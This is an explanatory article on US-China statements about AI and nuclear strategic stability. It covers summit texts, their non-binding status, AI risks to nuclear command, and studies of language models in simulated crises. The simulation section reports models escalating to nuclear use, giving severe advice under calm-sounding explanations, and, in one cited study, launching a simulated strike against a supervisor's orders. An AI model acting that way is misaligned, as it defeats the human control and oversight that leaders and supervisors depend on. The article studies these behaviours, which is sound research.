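# US-China statements on artificial intelligence and strategic stability

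## What counts as a US-China statement on AI and strategic risk?

Since November 2023, the presidents of the United States and China have made a few statements about artificial intelligence and the risk of war. The two best known were made at summits. In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up official talks on AI and a line for reporting serious AI incidents. Both countries have nuclear weapons and are the two leading AI powers. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes them as competing hard over military AI while both worrying about how it might affect nuclear decisions. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,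 tech disputes linger*, expected a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These statements are recorded in a mix of fact sheets, news-agency reports and remarks to television interviewers, which makes it easy to overstate what the two governments have agreed. None of them is a treaty, and few are contained in a single document.

### The forms a statement can take

A joint statement is a single text that both governments issue as their common position. Trump and Xi issued one in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, though Vladimir Putin was also a party to it. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points. The last reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of the four points mentions AI.

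Parallel statements are separate texts, one from each government, that report the same understanding in similar words. The September 2026 agreement took this form. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is item seven of eight in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both passages, which are nearly identical. But the American passage has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" where the Chinese one has an "AI Dialogue", and the next exchange is due "by" November in one and "in" November in the other. Super Intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White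 House said both leaders had agreed to use it, yet the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Drafters of a joint text would have had to settle even this small difference.

A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting or call. It can record agreements, but much of it records only what one leader told the other, so the verbs matter. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. On AI, Xi "said" that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is good evidence of his position but no evidence of Trump's. Readouts often report the visitor's words too. Xinhua reports Trump as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", but this is a Chinese account of an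 American position and needs checking against American sources. The White House published its own account of the trip a day later, under the headline *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026).

Officials also tell reporters what the leaders agreed. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken at face value, that commitment is far wider than the one at Lima, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include it. Trump himself said only that the two leaders agreed AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Oral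 accounts are the weakest form of evidence for an agreement because they provide no wording that both sides have accepted.

Finally, a government can declare its own policy unilaterally. Lonergan notes that China did so in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which warned of miscalculation and damage to "global strategic balance and stability". The Biden administration set out its own prohibitions in a national security memorandum a month before Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Unilateral declarations can be more detailed than anything two rivals would agree on, but they are also easier to withdraw because no other government has signed them.

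### Why the texts do not bind

Whether an international text is legally binding depends mainly on whether the parties meant it to be. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), part of the US federal regulations, sets out the test the US government uses. Two or more states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations must intend to take on obligations under international law. The undertaking must be significant, and its language must be precise enough to tell whether a party has performed. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of vague language, and the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord on security in Europe, as an example of a text with political weight but no legal force. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding, and even a spoken arrangement can be binding if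 it meets the other criteria.

A promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" fairly clearly fails the precision test. The incident channel is a closer case, since a communication line either exists or does not, but intent counts against it. The Chinese announcement is a list of summit outcomes that also welcomes two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, and it has no signature block, final clauses or date of entry into force. Under the regulation, such missing formalities can be evidence that the parties did not mean to be bound. The lack of intent is even clearer for the Shenzhen declaration, since Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters.

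US law still requires the government to report some non-binding texts to Congress. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making international commitments by executive agreement, without the Senate's consent and sometimes without Congress's knowledge. The Act covered only binding agreements until a 2022 amendment extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments". The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) sets out the current rules. Each month the secretary of state must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts that the government finalised in the previous month, with the legal authority for each. The State Department must then publish most of them, at least every 120 days.

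A non-binding instrument qualifies if the United States concludes it with a foreign government or other foreign body and it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. Relevant factors include its importance to relations with another country and the degree of public interest. A US-China agreement on AI incidents seems to qualify easily on those factors. The State Department has already cited its legal authority for at least one AI instrument, a multilateral "Political Understanding" on the responsible military use of AI.

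The exceptions are wide, though, and several of them fit the US-China texts rather well:

- Under the regulation, texts that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials will "in most instances" not go to Congress if the government publishes them within 30 days. The September fact sheet came out at once.
- The Act does not reach non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and a non-binding memorandum on that footing would be exempt.
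- Spoken commitments are a grey area. Officials must put a binding oral agreement into writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no equally explicit rule for non-binding ones. An understanding of the kind Bessent described on television may therefore never reach Congress as a text.

Congress can get around the first exception. A non-binding instrument qualifies automatically if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it, unless it falls under the military and intelligence exemption. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the terms of a detention arrangement with El Salvador, and the State Department handed over the diplomatic notes the following month. If the AI incident channel has written terms beyond the two published sentences, Congress could obtain them with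 a similar letter.

### Who speaks for each government

White House fact sheets and readouts are the nearest thing to an official US text on a summit. The State Department ordinarily conducts diplomacy, and its lawyers decide whether a document is binding. The Pentagon runs the armed forces and would have to turn any promise about military AI into orders and procurement rules. But the Treasury has been the main American voice on AI talks with China in 2026, even though its responsibilities are economic policy and sanctions.

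At the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. In 2026 the subject moved to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the agenda included an expiring trade truce, critical minerals and AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the AI discussion within consultations on economic and trade issues. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*, a May 2025 fact sheet on the Geneva tariff deal, names the same three negotiators.

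Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry afterwards described the New York session as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The reference to the mechanism is necessary because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier. Bessent was still speaking for the American side in November, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

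A practical argument for the arrangement is that the economic teams meet often and both presidents listen to them. But neither Bessent nor He commands any weapons, and AI is now discussed alongside tariffs and rare earths, so a trade dispute could delay progress on it. Military crisis communication is handled separately. China's September list puts the planned memorandum after the eight numbered items and names the two militaries as the parties to it.

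On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry issues readouts of leaders' meetings, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, often gives a fuller interpretation. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) contrasts Wang's account of the May 2026 Beijing summit, which stressed a broad strategic understanding, with the White House's, which stressed economic ties. The commerce ministry speaks for the trade mechanism, and so for the AI talks inside it. Xinhua, the state news agency, distributes the authoritative wording.

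Other Chinese bodies then repeat that wording. The foreign ministry's website carries *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), under the same title as Xinhua's list. ChinaTechNews credits the AI passage to the State Council, China's cabinet, whose website also published it. The military's English-language site reprinted Xinhua's text of the Shenzhen declaration within minutes. The same sentence in several official Chinese sources counts as one statement, and a reprint on a military website does not show that the People's Liberation Army has made its own commitment.

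### Terms the statements rely on

**Nuclear command, control and communications** (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, the officers who interpret their data, and the links that carry a leader's order to the forces. AI can be used well before the final order, for instance in software that sorts warning data.

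**Human control** is the principle that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision. Its scope varies between statements. At Lima it applied to the decision to use nuclear weapons, in Bessent's account to any military decision that uses AI, and in Xi's Shenzhen remarks to AI as a whole. None of these wordings specifies how much information or time the person must have.

**Confidence-building measures** are voluntary steps, such as notification or information exchange, that rivals take to reduce misunderstanding without limiting their weapons. The usual example is the Moscow-Washington hotline, set up in 1963 in response to the Cuban missile crisis. Lonergan classifies the AI Dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not limit either country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement.

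**Track 1** talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. **Track 2** talks are between non-official experts, who can try out ideas at less risk because they don't have that power. The Geneva and New York talks were Track 1. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since 2019.

In its nuclear sense, **strategic stability** is a condition in which neither side has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. Since May 2026, the term has also been part of a political formula. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes the two countries as building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) argues that the two governments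 meant different things by it.

### Chronology

- **15 November 2023, Woodside, California:** Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024, Geneva:** US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI.
- **16 November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **14 May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi hold their first meeting of the year.
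- **20 September 2026, New York:** Bessent and He Lifeng lead talks on trade and AI.
- **23–25 September 2026, Washington:** Xi makes a state visit, and both governments announce the AI Dialogue and the incident channel.
- **19 November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi hold their third meeting of the year and issue a declaration with Putin.

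## How could AI make a US-China crisis more dangerous?

AI could make a US-China crisis more dangerous even if humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima affirmation covers only that decision. It addresses the scenario that public discussion tends to start with, in which an algorithm launches nuclear weapons on its own. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, according to Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. But a president who keeps the decision still relies on warnings, assessments and lists of options, and AI can shape all of them. Other military uses of AI could also create the crisis in which the president has to decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that escalation could come from automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information acting on one another, without any machine choosing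 war.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), groups the risks under three headings: AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the credibility of a second strike, and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons. Having less time to decide can make each of these risks worse.

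### Errors in warning and advice

Warning satellites and radars produce far more data than officers can read, so militaries have good reason to let software sort it. If the software misclassifies a rocket test or a sensor fault as an attack, an officer who sees a high confidence score but not the reasons behind it might pass the alarm up. Leaders might then disperse missiles or put bombers on alert as a precaution, and the rival could detect those moves and respond in kind. By the time someone found the error, each side would have reason to be alarmed by the other's military moves.

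Testing cannot rule this out, because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack and developers have to test against simulations. SIPRI lists reliability, transparency and human oversight as serious concerns about AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

AI can also make errors when it is used to summarise intelligence, predict a rival's moves or compare courses of action. These errors may be harder to catch than a false missile track, which a second radar can disprove, because no instrument can show that a summary has misjudged what Xi or Trump intends. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who studies how AI models behave in simulated crises, thinks this is the more realistic worry. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but strategists already use models for advice,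 which shapes their discussions.

The usual safeguard against AI errors is to have a person check the machine's output. **Automation bias**, the tendency to accept that output even when other evidence contradicts it, can make the check useless.

### Why most alarms could be false

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the human check. The figures are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. That sounds accurate, but when it raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only:

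(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

A million such days would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 days. Because attacks are so rare, even a small error rate produces about ten times as many false alarms as true ones.

Now add a person who examines each alarm independently, passing 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

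| Who passes the alarm to leaders | True alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine alone | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A person who checks independently | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| A person who defers to the machine | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

A reviewer who defers to the system filters out no false alarms, although an organisation chart would show a human in the loop whether or not the reviewer defers. Even partial deference removes most of the benefit of review. If the reviewer passed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, only about 16% of the alarms that reached leaders would be real.

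The check has to be independent in practice, because a reviewer who looks at the same data through the same software will tend to repeat the software's mistakes. A reviewer can also dismiss real alarms, as the one in the example does with five of the 99. A government that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike may not accept that risk, and will be tempted to rely on the machine instead. Even with a good check, about one in three confirmed alarms is false.

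### Less time to decide

Military competition pressures each side to decide faster, which leaves less time for careful checking. If one side can use AI to find targets and plan strikes in minutes, the other must also decide in minutes or risk responding too late. To save time, it may skip a second check, consult fewer people, or approve responses in advance.

Officials on both sides describe AI in terms that give planners who believe them a strong reason to speed up everything that comes before a nuclear decision. The head of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for tasks including sensing, planning and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wanted the technology to preserve human judgement and reduce miscalculation.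 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Neither official was proposing to automate nuclear decisions themselves.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but this helps only if they use that time to check the analysis and the rival does the same. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow a problem down so that tempers can cool. China's system may need that time more than most. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

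### Finding missiles and submarines

A nuclear state deters attack by making sure that some of its weapons would survive to strike back. Mobile missiles and submarines would survive mainly because the other side does not know where they are. AI could help the other side find them by combining satellite images, radar returns, underwater sound and intercepted signals, none of which would be enough alone.

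*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how the danger then builds in stages. If one side can locate most of the other's weapons, a preventive strike becomes more feasible and carries less risk of retaliation. In response, the vulnerable side keeps its forces closer to hair-trigger alert. It also has to take more ambiguous signs of an attack seriously, which makes false alarms more common. If operators of the illustrative system above lowered its threshold so that it missed no attacks, and false alarms rose to 3 days in 1,000, only about 3% of alarms would be real.

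Using AI to track China's nuclear forces could make a crisis more dangerous even if the tracking didn't work, because Chinese leaders need only fear that it might. They have particular reason to fear it because China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, quotes a November 2025 Chinese white paper that lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. These could protect its nuclear forces without a change in the no-first-use policy, but they would also make China more dependent on the accuracy of its warning system.

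A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, argued that instability caused by AI is "not completely unsolvable", because a state can harden its missile silos against a first strike. Building more missiles would also help, but would fuel the arms race that strategic stability is supposed to prevent.

### Cyber operations that reach command networks

An AI system that runs a cyber operation may malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. If it gets into a nuclear command network, the country that owns the network may have only minutes to work out whether its rival ordered the intrusion, according to the US and Chinese experts whose work AsiaOne describes. The intrusion could be espionage, an accident, or the start of an attack meant to stop the leadership from giving orders. If it is an attack, waiting for a firm answer is dangerous because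 the country may lose the communication links it needs to order retaliation.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes a scenario in which neither country intends to attack. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. If both defences are automatic, several rounds could pass before an official on either side noticed. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings both want limits on such operations, and Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

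China's Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, which makes confusion more likely. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing could mistake an American intrusion aimed at the conventional missiles for preparation for a nuclear strike. A report that Saalman cites suggests that in a nuclear campaign, orders would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. The nuclear chain of command may therefore be more separate from the conventional one than the shared force implies. But a Chinese officer who found an intruder would still not know whether it was meant to stop at conventional systems.

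### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Almost all the evidence on how AI would advise leaders in a crisis comes from simulations. In an early one, summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, five language models all escalated in ways that were hard to predict. More recent experiments, with newer models and better designs, have produced conflicting results about how aggressive the models are.

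In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

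In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the story. The software also simulated accidents by randomly replacing some moves with more aggressive ones. It told only the player who had made the move, so the opponent could mistake the accident for a deliberate escalation. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed a lesser nuclear move to the top of the scale. Threats did little to calm the crises, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

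In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, got a different result. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the analysts told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game drive escalation more than the model does. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

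*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. The classic texts on nuclear strategy that models are trained on are mostly about threats and resolve, and contain much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Official doctrine skews the training data further, because governments that want to deter an attack have to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they may be.

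In the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), AI models recommended nuclear threats more often than nuclear use. The study gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers by varying the country and the framing and asking every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The models' own country of origin explained little, since the two most escalatory models, GLM and DeepSeek, and the least escalatory, ERNIE, are all Chinese.

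The models' answers also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistent answers were not necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

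The language in which a model is prompted can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the final move in a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. Each model played each version 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game is highly artificial, because a launch guaranteed victory and the instructions did not mention civilians. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese but not Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English, so neither study shows how these models would advise a Chinese official in Mandarin.

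Fewer studies compare models with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of options that students at American universities had used in four crisis exercises, one of them on the United States, China and Taiwan. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The actions they chose became significantly more severe between rounds, but their explanations stressed stability and cooperation throughout. This makes human oversight harder, because an official who skims the explanation could miss how severe the recommended action has become.

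An AI model may also disobey the person in charge. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 models included cases in which a model launched a simulated nuclear strike against a supervisor's orders.

These experiments record what models do, so they provide little evidence about how likely a real war is. Panda and Reddie point out that humans will still make the decisions in any plausible nuclear crisis, and none of the experiments tests whether a president would follow a model's advice. Most have no human baseline, and none can be calibrated against a real nuclear war. Models can also repeat known history instead of reasoning about the scenario. In the Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Payne's 95% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in the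 Taiwan Strait. The finding that models' answers are unstable is more solid, because Jensen and colleagues measured it over thousands of repeated questions, and it is reason enough not to rely on a single answer in a crisis.

### The case that AI could help

Better warning could make a crisis safer, mainly by reducing false alarms. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to 1 day in 10,000, about half of all alarms would be real. Among alarms confirmed by the same independent check, about 95% would be real. Raising the detection rate would help less, because the system already catches 99% of attacks.

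Some Chinese experts have made this argument for years. The 2018 Tsinghua report said that when nuclear powers distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could strengthen arms control agreements by making early warning more reliable and reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient. Saalman describes both arguments but also finds other Chinese experts who fear that AI will weaken deterrence and intensify arms races.

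AI may help outside a crisis as well. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. Staff could use simulated opponents to find weak points in a plan long before anyone depends on it. Unstable answers are less of a problem in this kind of planning, since analysts can run the same question hundreds of times and see how much the answers vary.

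Some of AI's benefits and dangers come from the same capability. Software that counts missile launchers to verify an agreement can also find them for a strike. A military can measure a warning system's false alarm rate in peacetime, but it can't be sure the rate will hold in a crisis, when the rival's forces are moving in unfamiliar ways. People are also more likely to defer to a system that has been right for years, which makes their review useless. So AI-aided warning is probably stabilising if the people who review it stay independent, but AI-aided tracking is much harder to make reassuring to the side being tracked.

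### Public evidence on AI in nuclear command

The extent of these risks today depends on what AI the two militaries have already installed, and there is little public information about that. SIPRI identifies early warning, intelligence, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as areas where AI could be useful, but this doesn't show that either military has deployed it there. Saalman compared official documents with technical, media and industry reports and found much more official material on the American side, with China "a distant second".

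**United States.** The reports indicate that the military may have integrated AI, or is integrating it, into diagnostics and mission assurance, which means checking that equipment works. This applies to the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system and to a communications terminal that serves aircrews. AI also supports maintenance planning for the B-52 bomber, and the national laboratories use OpenAI models. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Unlike the Lima affirmation, that wording covers the information a president receives. The Trump administration did not issue its own review in 2025, so its position is less certain.

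China's official texts give principles and few operational details, so most of the evidence is indirect. Outside analysts believe China is building a layered network of long-range radars and early-warning satellites that would feed joint command posts. Saalman infers that AI would help the Rocket Force sift this data quickly, but this does not prove that such AI is in service. Her survey also lists AI for situational awareness and decision-making in radars, early-warning platforms and the nuclear-capable H-6N bomber, and for guidance in the DF-26 missile.

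Public evidence does not show that either country has given a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It also does not show how much time an officer in either country has to question an AI-generated warning, or whether that officer can see data the software has not filtered.

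## What does each government mean by strategic stability?

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear strategists had used "strategic stability" for decades in a much narrower sense that concerns nuclear forces, while the sense in the agreement covers tariffs, Taiwan and China's standing as a great power. Both governments still use the narrower sense too, so readers have to work out which one applies when the term appears near a sentence about AI.

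### The nuclear sense

American strategists worked out the idea of strategic stability around 1960. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. A bomber force that the enemy can destroy on the ground deters very little. To deter, a country needs forces that can survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, and get enough weapons past the enemy's defences.

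Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described how fear of a surprise attack can reinforce itself. He compared the problem to an encounter between a householder with a gun and an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

**First-strike stability**, or crisis stability, exists when that fear gives neither side a reason to attack first. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why it depends on retaliation. Say that a country suffers 100 units of damage if its rival strikes first. If the country strikes first instead, the rival hits back with whatever survives and does L units of damage. A leader who puts the probability of an attack at p, and who cares only about limiting damage, will strike first when:

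100p > L

If most of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike, L might be 90, and the leader would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming before striking. If a first strike would destroy most of them, L might be 20, and the threshold would fall to 20%. A leader who thought an attack 65% likely, the figure for an independently confirmed alarm in the earlier example, would wait in the first case and strike in the second. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect the other to attack.

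**Arms-race stability** exists when neither side needs to build more weapons to keep its ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 300 weapons and a first strike would destroy 90% of them, leaving 30. Its rival then builds a missile defence that can stop 20 warheads. That defence would hardly matter against all 300, but it cuts the retaliation from 30 warheads to 10. To get back to 30, the country needs 500 weapons, because 50 would survive a first strike and the defence would stop 20 of those. The rival's planners see 200 new weapons and ask for more of their own.

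The United States and the Soviet Union eventually wrote this reasoning into their agreements. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. In a joint statement in June 1990, the two governments promised to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable and remove incentives for a first strike.

### Why Washington avoids the words "mutual vulnerability"

Two countries are mutually vulnerable when each could do unacceptable damage to the other even after suffering a first strike, whether or not either government admits it. American governments came close to admitting this to Moscow when they limited missile defences, but they have been much more careful with Beijing. The Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 offered China talks on strategic stability without conceding vulnerability. Two years later, an advisory board told the State Department to treat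 mutual vulnerability with China as a fact, but administrations of both parties have still avoided saying so.

The main worry is about allies. If an American president said publicly that China could always destroy American cities, the Japanese government might wonder whether the United States would risk those cities to defend Tokyo. Beijing might also feel safer using conventional force around Taiwan if it thought fear of retaliation would keep the United States from escalating. An official admission would also make it harder to justify spending on missile defences and other weapons that could limit the damage from a Chinese attack.

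Beijing wants the admission for roughly the same reasons. It fears that American missile defences and precision weapons are meant to take away its ability to retaliate. The admission would give Chinese diplomats an American text to cite against new interceptors, though it would not remove any existing ones. By making it, Washington would also be treating China as the kind of nuclear power that the Soviet Union was.

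China's leaders still use "strategic stability" in the nuclear sense as well as in the new formula. *Putin and Xi Say Trump’s Plan for ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense System* reports that on 20 May 2026, six days after Xi's summit with Trump in Beijing, Xi and Putin condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, as "a clear threat to strategic stability". Their objection is nearly the same as the 1960s argument about defences and retaliation.

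Trump has since endorsed a position close to this. In the Shenzhen declaration of November, published by Xinhua, the US, Russian and Chinese presidents "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security" and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won. The White House also published the text, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not use the word "vulnerability" or mention missile defence, though its statement that a nuclear war cannot be won could be read as implying vulnerability.

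### The formula of May 2026

According to Yu (2026), in *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can ‘constructive strategic stability’ last?*, Xi introduced the new formula at the Beijing summit on 14 May. Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, notes that the US government had already adopted "strategic stability" in February. Even so, Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Trump's acceptance of the Chinese framework as unexpected.

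The White House fact sheet in May said that the two countries should build the relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". That phrase appears in a passage about stability and confidence "for businesses and consumers". The fact sheet calls two new boards, for trade and investment, the cornerstone of the agreement. The only nuclear issues it covers are Iran and North Korea, and it does not mention American or Chinese weapons, Taiwan or AI.

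China defines strategic stability far more broadly. A 2026 Xinhua commentary, *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability*, explains it as "cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and promises of peace". Foreign minister Wang Yi had already set out its requirements in May, in answers to reporters published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He said the "bottom line" was that both sides abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's core interests, political systems and right to development. He also wanted competition to stay within "proper limits".

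The three communiqués, of 1972, 1979 and 1982, set the terms on which Washington and Beijing restored relations, including what each government said about Taiwan. China calls matters on which it will not compromise its "core interests", and Taiwan is the first of them. Wang's bottom line therefore makes Taiwan part of strategic stability, although the formula does not mention it.

### How "respect" got in

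By September Beijing had a longer version of the formula. Xinhua's list of summit outcomes opens with a relationship "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi told reporters travelling with Xi that enriching the formula this way was an important political outcome of the visit (Wang Qi, 2026, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*).

*In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted* (Yew, 2026) traces Xi's desire for the word to 2013, when he proposed a "new model of major-country relations" that included mutual respect. The Obama administration never fully embraced the proposal because it feared "mutual respect" might oblige the United States to defer to China on Taiwan and other core interests.

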